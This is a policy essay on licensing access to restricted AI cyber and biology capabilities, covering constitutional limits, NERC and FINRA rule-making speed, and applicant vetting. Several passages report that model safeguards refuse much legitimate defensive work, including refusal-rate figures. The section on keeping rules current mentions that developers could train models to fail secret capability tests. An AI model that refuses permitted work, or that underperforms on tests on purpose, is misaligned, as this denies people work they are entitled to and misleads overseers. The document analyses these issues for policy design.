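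### A supervising agency that answers to the president

These cases all assume that a government agency oversees the private body. The question of who controls that agency became more pressing on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although a statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The majority reasoned that people who exercise the president's power must answer to him.

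Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reads the decision as covering the heads of many other independent agencies. The Court did not decide whether its reasoning applies to the Federal Reserve, but it very likely applies to the SEC and FERC, because both write binding rules and punish violations. A supervising agency built around CAISI would have had little independence to lose, since CAISI already belongs to the Commerce Department. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the more drastic possibility that the agencies themselves may be unlawful if Congress could not lawfully make them independent. The Court struck down only the commissioners' job protection.

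*Slaughter* leaves the legal case for a supervised SRO intact and, if anything, makes the line of responsibility clearer, from the private body to the agency to the president. But it makes the usual constitutional remedy politically risky, because every power Congress gives the agency to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine also becomes, in practice, a power for the White House. A president who wanted to keep restricted capabilities from a particular university could dismiss agency heads who refused to help.

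Congress could limit this danger by writing the grounds for refusing a licence into the statute, requiring written reasons, and letting a court enforce both. It could also give the agency a power like FERC's, to reject criteria but not write them, instead of one like the SEC's, which includes rewriting them. The White House could then veto who gets access but not dictate the list. However, a court would be somewhat more likely to find the agency's control too weak. With the courts divided, I would accept the political risk and give the agency the power to rewrite, because a body that loses in court cannot license anyone.

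### The constitutional case against an AI body

Some critics think no amount of agency review would be enough. Morgan (2026), a litigator at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in a paper for the foundation, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. He relies on the Appointments Clause, under which the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, though Congress may allow simpler appointment for junior ones. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce federal securities law and write regulations, yet none of them were appointed in either way. Morgan argues that if they do the work of federal officers, they must be appointed as officers, and that an AI body would have the same defect.

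The usual reply is that FINRA is a private company helping the SEC, so its staff, like a contractor's, are not federal officers. The strength of this reply depends on how Congress sets up the body. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes because a special law had created it to serve public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. FINRA clearly does not meet that test, because it grew out of an industry association and the SEC does not choose its board.

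An AI body might not fail the test so clearly. If Congress created the body and the supervising agency appointed a public majority to its board, it would look much like Amtrak. Its governors would then probably have to be appointed as the Constitution requires. After *Slaughter*, they might also have to be removable, which would defeat Thomas's plan to let only the board remove a governor. It would be safer for scientific societies and public-interest groups to choose most of the outside governors.

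Staying clear of *Lebron* might not be enough. Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack company, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the racing authority's leaders need constitutional appointments even though the Authority is nominally private. The company stresses in its petition that the Authority's founders incorporated it only weeks before Congress acted. SAFA or Google's FARO would be similarly new. In September 2026, Supreme Court Report gave this petition a 28 percent chance of being granted, much lower than the government's petition but still far above average.

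Defenders of FINRA also point to its long history. I would not give this argument much weight, since the precedent that *Slaughter* overruled was more than 90 years old.

Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a paper by Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who takes a less absolute position. He accepts the usual arguments about expertise and speed, and adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. He calls the case for delegation serious but incomplete, because self-regulation under government audit has repeatedly failed and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

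The Cato Institute essay describes the barrier as a dilemma. If supervision is loose, a private body exercises public power without enough accountability, but tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was supposed to avoid. The essay proposes that private organizations do the research, standard-setting, testing and auditing. A federal agency would make any decision that punishes a company or shuts it out of the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. The essay also proposes replacing the single AI regulator with several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise one for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biology.

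Cato's proposal is about testing models, but its division by field would also suit access licences well. Developers already lift cyber and biology safeguards separately, and people who can judge a virology laboratory can seldom judge a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. Cato also wants rival evaluators within each field because they would push one another towards better tests, but rival licensing bodies would give applicants a reason to look for the most lenient one. Cato acknowledges this danger and proposes a common federal minimum, but a single body for each field would be simpler.

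### Would a refusal have to wait for the agency?

A developer that turns a customer away today is only declining a sale. Under a licensing statute, if the body refused to license an applicant, no member could sell to that applicant, even if it wanted to. A private body would then be excluding the applicant from a market, which is what troubled the D.C. Circuit in *Alpine*.

Refusing an applicant is still less serious than expelling a member, because the applicant keeps whatever it had before, whereas Alpine had an existing business to lose. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit stays out while it appeals to the SEC. The Exchange Act similarly lets a person ask the SEC to review a limit on their access to a member's services, but the limit stays in force unless the SEC suspends it.

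A broker can keep trading while an expulsion is suspended, but suspending a refusal of AI access would give a restricted capability to someone who had just failed the vetting, which no sensible statute would allow. The applicant must therefore wait without access during the agency's review, so the speed of that review matters more than whether it comes before or after the refusal.

Most first refusals could therefore probably take effect immediately in the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps in Washington, if the agency could review the whole file afresh and had a short deadline. As in the government's video example, an official could review all the evidence, because a licensing file would contain identity documents, a research plan and a description of security measures. The official would also need to be able to judge a laboratory's safeguards, since fresh review would otherwise be of little use.

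The Fifth Circuit might well disagree, because it objected to private enforcement power itself, not just to how the Authority used it. A Texas company that was refused a license could sue there. Congress could avoid most of the risk by having the body recommend refusals and the agency issue them. If the body received 10,000 applications a year and recommended refusing 1,000, a small agency team could review those 1,000 files, concentrating on the perhaps 200 that applicants contested.

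An agency official should sign any contested refusal, even though it would take less effort to let a recommendation become final after 30 days of agency inaction, much as NERC's penalties do. The FCC's 14-day rule suggests that silence can sometimes count as approval, but that rule concerned financial projections. A court could reasonably require more when the decision excludes a named person.

Withdrawing a licence is the harder case because a security company might have built its whole business on a restricted model, and losing access could ruin it, as expulsion would have ruined Alpine. The body should therefore expect to need agency review before it withdraws one. That review could be too slow if, say, thieves have stolen the company's login details, so the agency would need someone on call who could order a temporary suspension within hours. The developer could act even sooner if its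 contract let it cut off a customer whose account looked compromised, because that would be a private decision and not an exercise of public power.

The doctrine protects people whom a private body restrains, but it does little for those whom a careless approval might harm. A successful applicant will not appeal, so if Congress wanted the agency to catch bad approvals, it would have to let the agency review them on its own initiative.

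### What a voluntary body could do without a statute

A body like SAFA could do a fair amount of this work without a new law. The Cato Institute notes that voluntary testing protocols, technical guidance and nonbinding evaluations raise a different constitutional question from fines or blocked releases. By the same reasoning, a voluntary body could publish criteria for access, vet applicants who consent, and issue certificates that developers could choose to rely on, so that a hospital could go through one check instead of three.

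Contracts could give the body some additional power. Developers could agree to be audited and to pay fixed sums if they break the body's rules, and certified users could agree to keep logs and accept inspections. But the body could not compel evidence from anyone who had no contract with it, and a developer that disliked its decisions could leave once its contract allowed.

If competing developers all agreed not to sell to anyone without the body's certificate, a rejected applicant could sue them for an illegal boycott under antitrust law. It would be safer for the body to report its findings and let each developer decide for itself whether to sell. An applicant refused by one developer could then try another, which would protect people from an unfair finding but would also give a dangerous applicant several chances.

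Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, would start with a voluntary body to build the testing system and learn what works. He calls compulsory participation the "constitutional hinge" and would have Congress vote again on any mandatory scheme after five years. Starting with a voluntary body would also suit user licensing, since it could find out how many people apply and how often reviewers disagree about them before anyone had to defend a refusal in court. But the body would have to remain voluntary in practice, because if officials began ordering developers to turn away anyone without a certificate, a rejected applicant could argue that the government had given its power to a private body without a statute authorizing this or an agency to hear an appeal.

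## How the rules are written and kept up to date

Supporters of an AI SRO often argue that an industry body can write rules faster and with more expertise than a government agency. Thomas makes this claim without giving any times. The dates NERC publishes for its own standards are not encouraging. Three standards that reached its trustees in June 2026 had taken between 11 months and three and a half years to get that far, and the quickest was the one with a deadline set by FERC.

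### How the industry writes a NERC standard

Anyone may ask NERC for a new standard. The Standards Committee, which represents the different parts of the industry, decides whether the request is complete enough to work from, invites comments on it for 30 days and appoints a drafting team of industry volunteers. The team publishes a draft for at least 45 days, and companies and other registered voters vote on it in the last ten. The draft passes if three-quarters of the people who signed up for the ballot respond and the weighted vote in favour reaches two-thirds. If it fails, the team usually revises it and tries again. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper by a task force on reforming the process, describes these repeated ballots as "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". Once a draft passes, NERC's trustees adopt the standard and file it with FERC for approval.

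NERC divides voters into ten segments and averages the segments' shares of yes votes, so 200 transmission owners count for no more than 15 small consumers. A no vote counts only if the voter explains it. A segment with fewer than ten voters gets proportionally less weight, so one with four voters has 40 percent of full weight. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short of voters. An AI licensing body that gave researchers and the public a vote might also have too few voters, and might have to pay people to take part.

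A segment's power to block rules also depends on how many segments there are. If an AI body had only three equal segments, for developers, researchers and the public, a united developer segment could block any rule that lacked unanimous support from the other two. In a ballot with ten full segments, a united segment controls only a tenth of the vote.

### Eleven months or five years

Many solar farms can drop off the grid at once if the electronics that connect them react badly to a disturbance. Companies did not have to report these events because NERC's rule on reporting sudden losses of power had thresholds meant for large conventional plants. NERC published a report on one such event, with recommendations, in November 2020. In May 2023 the Standards Committee opened a project to change the rule. The first draft won only 32 percent approval that September, and the second won 91 percent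 in January 2026. That draft went to the trustees on 17 June 2026, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), 37 months after the project began and more than five and a half years after the report. It still needed FERC's approval.

A standard on protecting substations from physical attack took even longer to draft. In December 2022, after a rise in attacks, FERC ordered NERC to review the existing standard. The first new draft won less than 12 percent approval in 2024, and the drafting team did not win more than two-thirds approval until its fourth attempt, in May 2026. The standard reached the trustees 42 months after FERC's order.

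The third standard extends the monitoring of power companies' internal computer networks. FERC ordered it in June 2025 and gave NERC until 1 September 2026 to file it. The first draft won 84 percent of the vote, and the standard reached the trustees 11 months after the project began. It was easier to write than the other two because FERC had already decided what it should cover, but the deadline probably also helped.

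Shortening the public comment periods would not have reduced the delay much. The three comment periods on the solar standard lasted 145 days in total, about an eighth of the project. Nearly 20 months passed between the end of one comment period and the start of the next ballot, and some of that time was presumably spent answering comments and redrafting.

Standards can also wait at FERC for approval. In March, FERC (2026) approved two successive versions of the same cyber security standard at once, and the newer will replace the older.

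Sometimes the industry vote fails. In 2024 NERC's trustees twice used a special power to finish standards that FERC had ordered and the industry could not agree on. One covered keeping solar and similar plants running through grid disturbances, and the other covered preparing power plants for cold weather. The trustees had held this power for more than a decade without using it.

### Does industry drafting make better rules?

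NERC argues that its process produces better standards because experts raise objections early. According to NERC's task force, few standards face a challenge after NERC files them, and approval tends to come faster than for other kinds of regulation. But the task force also found that voters often read a draft mainly to see what compliance would cost them, and that this had repeatedly caused ballots to fail.

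The substation standard shows that companies do not always get the rules they want. Some owners with no critical substations wanted to assess their risks every 60 months, but the draft, written under an order from FERC, kept the interval at 36. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect a voluntary industry scheme for AI security to benefit from technical knowledge but perhaps to set weaker standards to attract companies. Compulsory membership would remove that reason for weak standards, though members could still vote for rules that are cheap to follow.

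### NERC's attempts to speed up

In February 2022, NERC's trustees asked their staff for ways to speed up the process. NERC (2022) proposed abolishing the final ballot, which only confirms a vote that has already passed. The rules that took effect in 2023 kept the final ballot but let a drafting team skip it if the previous vote had reached 85 percent approval. They also shortened repeat comment periods and let the trustees order a standard on an urgent problem.

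The reform saved little time. NERC estimated in a report to FERC, *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025), that shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all its projects. Skipping a final ballot had saved ten days on one project, and the trustees had not used their new power. The Standards Committee had also become more cautious. When staff recommended a quick, informal comment period for a request, the committee insisted on a slower, formal one about 19 percent of the time before the reform and 83 percent afterwards.

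In February 2025 the trustees set up the task force to attempt a more radical reform. One option was to drop ballots and just take public comments, as federal agencies do. This would make the timetable more predictable, but nobody would know how much support a standard had, and opponents might challenge it later. The plan the trustees accepted in February 2026 keeps the vote but moves it to the end, to confirm a consensus that earlier discussion should have produced. NERC would also abolish the Standards Committee and set priorities twice a year, according to *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026). NERC is also exploring whether AI could write first drafts.

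NERC intends to put the new rules to its trustees in spring 2027, five years after the trustees first asked for ideas. The most important part is meant to reform the balloting system, but it must first win two-thirds of the vote under the current system.

### FINRA's shorter route

FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it without an industry vote, and FINRA files it with the SEC. Under the Exchange Act, the SEC has 45 days after publishing the proposal to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings, and can extend this to 90 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 240 days of publication. A rule counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline.

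These are legal limits, not typical times, and they exclude the months or years FINRA may spend drafting and consulting before it files. NERC's figures include drafting but not FERC's review, so the two sets of times are not directly comparable. Still, FINRA's staff do not need the support of two-thirds of the industry, and the SEC cannot delay a proposal indefinitely. An AI licensing body should probably copy FINRA on both points. Applicants and the public would then have no vote on the rules and would have to influence them through comments and board seats.

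### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) over the n months a rule is in force.

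| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's first deadline on a FINRA rule | 45 days | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| SEC's last deadline on a FINRA rule | 240 days | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| NERC network monitoring, project start to trustees | 11 months | 3.1 | 8 times |
| NERC solar reporting, project start to trustees | 37 months | 10.3 | 1,240 times |
| NERC substations, FERC order to trustees | 42 months | 11.7 | 3,250 times |

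The last two rows are not forecasts, because the trend may not last three years and software tasks are only a rough guide to dangerous work in biology. But even if an AI body's standard were written as quickly as the 11-month standard was, a body that began drafting when the best models could do one day's work would finish when they could do eight days' work.

Rules for checking a person's identity would go out of date much more slowly than rules that depend on what the latest model can do, such as the list of restricted capabilities and the level of security a licensee needs. The security level depends on the model because a stolen login becomes more dangerous as the model behind it improves.

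### Rules that can keep up

An AI body could put the lasting requirements in its rules and the details in technical annexes that its staff could revise within weeks. For example, a rule might require a licence to use any model that can break into well-defended software without expert help, and an annex would list the tests and pass marks. But a new pass mark could decide whether a university needs a licence, and the university might have no chance to object beforehand. A court would probably treat such a change as a rule, so the supervising agency would have to approve it. Staff could skip public comment to save time, but NERC's experience suggests that they would gain little, since two weeks of comment would take much less time than a stalled redraft.

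The tests should measure what a model can do, because a rule that named particular models would be out of date at the next release. Tests go out of date too. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. An AI body would have to keep paying for new tests. It would also have to keep some secret, or developers could train a model to fail them and avoid the restrictions. The public could then comment on what the secret tests were for but not on their questions.

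NERC issues alerts about sudden dangers. In May 2026 it urged power companies to take seven steps to deal with data centres, whose demand can drop within seconds. It was also drafting binding standards, which it planned to file by the end of the year, and it calls the alert a stopgap. Nonbinding advice might not be enough in AI, where a developer that followed it could lose sales to one that did not.

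An AI body would therefore need binding emergency rules that the supervising agency could approve within a day or two and that would expire on a fixed date. In 2010 FERC ordered NERC to examine how long its "urgent action" projects took and whether a permanent fix had arrived before the temporary one lapsed (NERC 2013). Emergency rules take effect without public comment, and repeated renewals can make them effectively permanent. But if they expire too soon, the danger returns before the replacement is ready. If the permanent rule took as long as NERC's network monitoring standard, a six-month emergency rule renewed once would barely last until it was ready. The body should invite comments on the day the emergency rule takes effect, so that they can shape the permanent one.

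None of this helps if the members don't want to write a rule. Thomas expects that, without outside pressure, an SRO would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a particular topic by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO failed to respond adequately. The agency would have to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its rules, and a court could review them.

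This is a stronger threat than FERC can make, since FERC cannot write a standard itself. But it gives drafting power to an agency under the president's control, and a developer with friends in the White House might deliberately let the deadline pass. The agency might also be slow, because it would normally have to follow the federal rule-making procedures that the SRO was meant to avoid. Congress could let the agency issue a temporary rule at once and take comments afterwards, but people would again have to follow a rule before they could object to it.

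Congress could also make delay expensive for developers by barring them from selling each new restricted capability until the body had criteria for licensing it. Developers would then lose sales every week they waited, whereas a power company loses little when a NERC standard is late because it avoids the cost of complying in the meantime. But hospitals and laboratories would have to wait too, and developers in a hurry might propose lax criteria. The supervising agency would have to be willing to reject those criteria even while customers complained about the delay.

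## How applicants for restricted AI capabilities are vetted

A licensing body would have to vet thousands of applicants it does not know. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet their own customers, and the licensing body would take over that work from both companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI vet users because their safeguards block legitimate work as well as crime. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its general models that stop most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

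In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June, Anthropic was expanding its group to around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026). The companies' programme pages give no figures for applications or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often the vetting goes wrong.

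### What a reviewer can check

Identity checks, usually done with a passport and a selfie, are most useful after something has gone wrong, because the developer and the police then know whom to look for. They also make it harder for a refused applicant to reapply under another name.

Checking an applicant's affiliation lets the reviewer rely on a hospital or university that has already hired them and presumably supervises them. A stated purpose is easy to invent, so it counts for more when someone else can confirm it, such as a client who has agreed in writing to a security test. Evidence of competence helps exclude careless users but not skilled criminals.

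The reviewer most wants to know whether the applicant means harm, but has no direct way to check. The applicant's security also matters, because anyone who steals an honest user's login can do everything that user can. The reviewer can attach conditions to an approval, such as keeping logs or limiting the number of users, which reduce the damage if the decision was a mistake.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet security workers

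OpenAI's programme, launched as Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. The upper tiers of both programmes cover penetration testing.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Limits and target times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches | Individuals and organizations | The newest general models keep their standard safeguards |
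| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default cap on users; decision in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 users; two weeks, though demand is causing delays |
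| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 users; no target time |

The tier an applicant receives can greatly affect what the model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95 percent of the requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 percent under Blue and 1.5 percent with no special access. Blue helps with ordinary defence, but for a penetration tester who needs the model for advanced work, getting Blue instead of Red is almost the same as being refused.

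OpenAI says an individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The company then weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement, and a large security company will meet it more easily than a freelancer will.

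Anthropic publishes more specific requirements. For Red Team Access, an organization must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs one recognized credential in its own name, which can be an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's in-house team must instead document the company's security programme, name the programme's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

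An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists further reasons for refusing an organization. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious if the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These judgements are as political as they are technical, and a licensing body would need its supervising agency's approval to adopt them as rules.

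After approval, users must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and they may not work for clients without a separate approval. Software enforces some of these conditions automatically, which a medical board cannot do with a doctor's licence. For example, if a customer on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the 75-user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

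The companies' own staff make nearly all these decisions, although Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, because security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. According to RUSI, some researchers are not sure what kind of access they have. A common body could at least standardize the names and meanings of the access tiers across developers.

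### Vetting biologists

OpenAI's biology programmes are for institutions, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. The institution must have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused or stolen that access.

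OpenAI also has a family of specialized life sciences models, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Request access* form calls for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, which is a stricter test than a lawful purpose. A lower tier, Discovery, covers everyday work such as planning experiments, and a higher one, Research, covers frontier biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for laboratories at US universities, where the lead scientist applies for the whole laboratory. It describes no route for a biologist working alone.

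The most developed public framework for such decisions comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins, and sorts them into four risk levels. A tool is rated higher if someone could use it to make a pathogen more harmful, and higher still if it was trained on new laboratory data, works across many organisms, or can produce designs unlike anything in nature.

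The checks also depend on how the user accesses the model. Someone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and pass it on. An API lets people use the model while it stays on the developer's servers, which prevents both and allows the developer to watch for suspicious requests. Carter and Butchello therefore require API users to pass only the checks for one level lower.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | To download the model | To use it through an API |
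|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No check | No check |
| 2, low | A broad model of genetic sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Be identifiable and legitimate | No check |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Also have a reason to use the tool | Be identifiable and legitimate |
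| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Also have a specific project that needs it | Also have a reason to use the tool |

A developer would establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and confirming a link to a relevant institution or group. It would establish that the user has a reason for access by verifying their identity more firmly, through a video call or government ID, and looking for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. It would verify a specific project by examining funding documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

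Developers keep their restricted models on their own servers, so a licensing body would mostly use the API column, which requires no proof of a specific project even for the most dangerous tools. That seems too lenient for the strongest general models. Carter and Butchello designed their tests for purely digital tools, because a digital design can't cause harm until someone makes it in a laboratory. They note that DNA synthesis companies ask more of customers who order dangerous sequences, and often require a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. GPT-Rosalind can help fix failed laboratory experiments, so it is closer to laboratory work than a tool that only predicts how a protein behaves. It would be reasonable to require a biosafety officer's signature for access to its highest tier.

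The framework also gives developers a practical reason to share the work of vetting users. Many academic groups that build such tools lack the staff to check users at levels 3 and 4, and Carter and Butchello expect shared platforms to check them more efficiently and consistently.

### What FINRA asks of a broker

A person who wants to sell securities to the public needs a FINRA member firm to file a registration form, Form U4, on their behalf. The form covers ten years of employment, along with criminal charges, customer complaints and bankruptcies. The firm must look into the applicant's background and submit fingerprints for an FBI check. The applicant also takes a general exam, which any adult can take without an employer, and a specialized one, which usually requires a firm's sponsorship.

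Federal law then excludes certain people through "statutory disqualification", including anyone convicted of a felony in the past ten years or barred by a securities regulator. A firm that still wants to employ such a person can ask FINRA for an exception, typically by promising to supervise them closely.

The registration form would be easy to adopt, because OpenAI's biology terms already require customers to report changes to their answers and treat a false answer as a breach of contract. A shared list of disqualified users would add more, because a user whom OpenAI removes for misuse can apply to Anthropic the next day, and Anthropic may not know about the removal. The grounds for disqualification would need exceptions like FINRA's, since a ban on everyone with a recent conviction for computer crime would exclude some people who now work in cyber defence.

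An exam would show an applicant's competence but not their motive. It would mainly help people without a well-known employer prove their skill. The self-regulatory body could let people take it without a sponsor, as FINRA does with its general exam.

The employer's role is much harder to copy. FINRA can punish a firm that supervises its brokers badly. A university or bank could similarly take on the duty of supervising its own staff, but an independent researcher has no employer to do this. Developers can partly make up for this because they can see what a licensee does with the model, whereas FINRA does not listen to brokers' phone calls as they happen.

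### Ten malicious applicants in ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 people and organizations apply in a year and 10 of them are malicious. If the vetting process catches 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest, it stops 8 malicious applicants and admits 2. It also refuses about 500 honest applicants, or roughly 62 for each malicious one it stops.

These numbers are illustrative, but any check will produce this pattern when malicious applicants are rare. Raising the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent would stop one more malicious applicant, while cutting wrongful refusals from 5 to 4 percent would let about a hundred more honest applicants through.

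Whether 62 is too many depends on what the capability can do. That number would be justified if it kept one person from starting an epidemic, but not if it kept one person from analysing malware, which they could probably do with other tools anyway. A single standard for all restricted capabilities would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Tiers let the body concentrate its effort where mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose 8,000 applicants, 4 of them malicious, want only the lower tier, and 2,000, 6 of them malicious, want the upper tier. The lower-tier check takes 15 minutes, catches half of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the honest ones. The upper-tier check takes four hours, catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 8 percent of the honest ones. Together the checks take 10,000 hours, the same as spending one hour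 on every applicant.

The body would now refuse about 240 honest applicants instead of 500. About 160 of them would have wanted the upper tier, and most of those could still have the lower one. Anthropic already gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to it while it considers the rest of their application. On average, 0.6 malicious applicants would reach the upper tier each year. Two more would reach the lower tier, which is tolerable only if that tier is fairly harmless. OpenAI's 2 percent figure for Blue suggests that a developer can achieve this, at least for advanced attacks.

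Monitored trial access would help the borderline cases. The body could admit 120 of those 160 honest applicants for three months, with tight limits and frequent reviews of their logs. Suppose one malicious applicant whose application resembles theirs also gets in, and monitoring catches half of such people before they do serious harm.

| Method | Honest applicants refused the tier they wanted | Malicious users with the strongest tools | Malicious users with weaker tools |
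|---|---|---|---|
| One check for everyone | 500 | 2 | 0 |
| Two tiers | 240 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Two tiers with trials | 120 | 1.1 | 2 |

Compared with tiers alone, the trials would spare 120 honest applicants but let in an average of one more malicious user every two years. This tradeoff is probably good in penetration testing, where an attack usually takes many steps and the logs may show its target. It is worse in biology, where a single answer might be all a malicious user needs and the developer cannot take it back. A patient attacker might also behave well for the three months of the trial.

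Letting refused applicants reapply also makes it more likely that a malicious one will be approved. Anthropic allows another attempt after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. But if each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, a malicious applicant who tried five times would have a 67 percent chance of getting in. Reviewers should therefore see earlier applications and check whether the applicant has added new evidence, such as a certificate, or only rewritten their story, which is not a good reason to reconsider.

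Applying to several developers has a similar effect. If three developers each ran the 80 percent check independently, about 5 of the 10 malicious applicants would get past at least one of them, compared with 2 under a single licensing body. This is probably the best argument for common vetting, though a wrongful refusal would then apply at every developer. Separate checks only partly protect honest applicants from this, since an unknown employer or a missing certificate is likely to count against them everywhere.

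OpenAI concedes in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it also relies on its other safeguards. The company says it has had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue and ask them to verify again after finding a fault in its verification process.

### A two-person security firm

Average error rates can hide differences between groups of applicants. If 1,000 of the honest applicants were independent researchers and small firms, and they received 400 of the 500 wrongful refusals, their refusal rate would be 40 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the other honest applicants.

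Two hypothetical applicants are penetration testers who left a large consultancy eight months ago to start their own firm. They test the networks of three small hospitals that cannot afford a big company. One holds a recognized certificate in offensive security. The other is self-taught and has found several flaws listed in the CVE catalogue, but the credits are in her own name. They want a model that can write exploits for these tests.

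They would probably not qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers, and this one meets neither condition. It could avoid both requirements by finding a new flaw and taking credit for it in the firm's name, but that would show skill and little about honesty. Applying as individuals would not help, because individuals can get only Defense Access. Even after joining the programme, the firm would need separate approval to use the model for the hospitals.

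OpenAI might be more flexible, since it publishes no minimum age or size for firms that want Daybreak Red and allows users to test other people's systems with explicit permission. But under its terms for cyber access, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Such a claim could be manageable for a bank but could bankrupt the two testers, perhaps even if a thief had used their login.

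Carter and Butchello warn that in biology, too, tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One person they interviewed said that some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will lose them funding or expose them to intimidation. The interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to look at the evidence instead of leaving the decision to automated checks.

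A licensing body could accept other evidence that applicants meet its requirements. The self-taught tester could sit an exam or present a credential that stays valid when she changes employers. The hospitals could confirm directly that they hired the firm and approved the tests, which is better evidence of an honest purpose than the firm's age. The body could then offer a three-month trial, restricted to the three hospitals' networks, with the developer's logs available for review. It could also require insurance up to a fixed amount instead of unlimited liability.

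The two testers would still have to secure their devices and logins as well as a large company does, because a thief could do just as much damage with their access as with the company's. The body could make this affordable by lending small licensees approved laptops and security keys, or by having developers provide a locked-down online workspace. Either would cost money, but otherwise the three hospitals would be left with testers who have weaker tools than the criminals attacking them.

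## What data access committees show about vetting users

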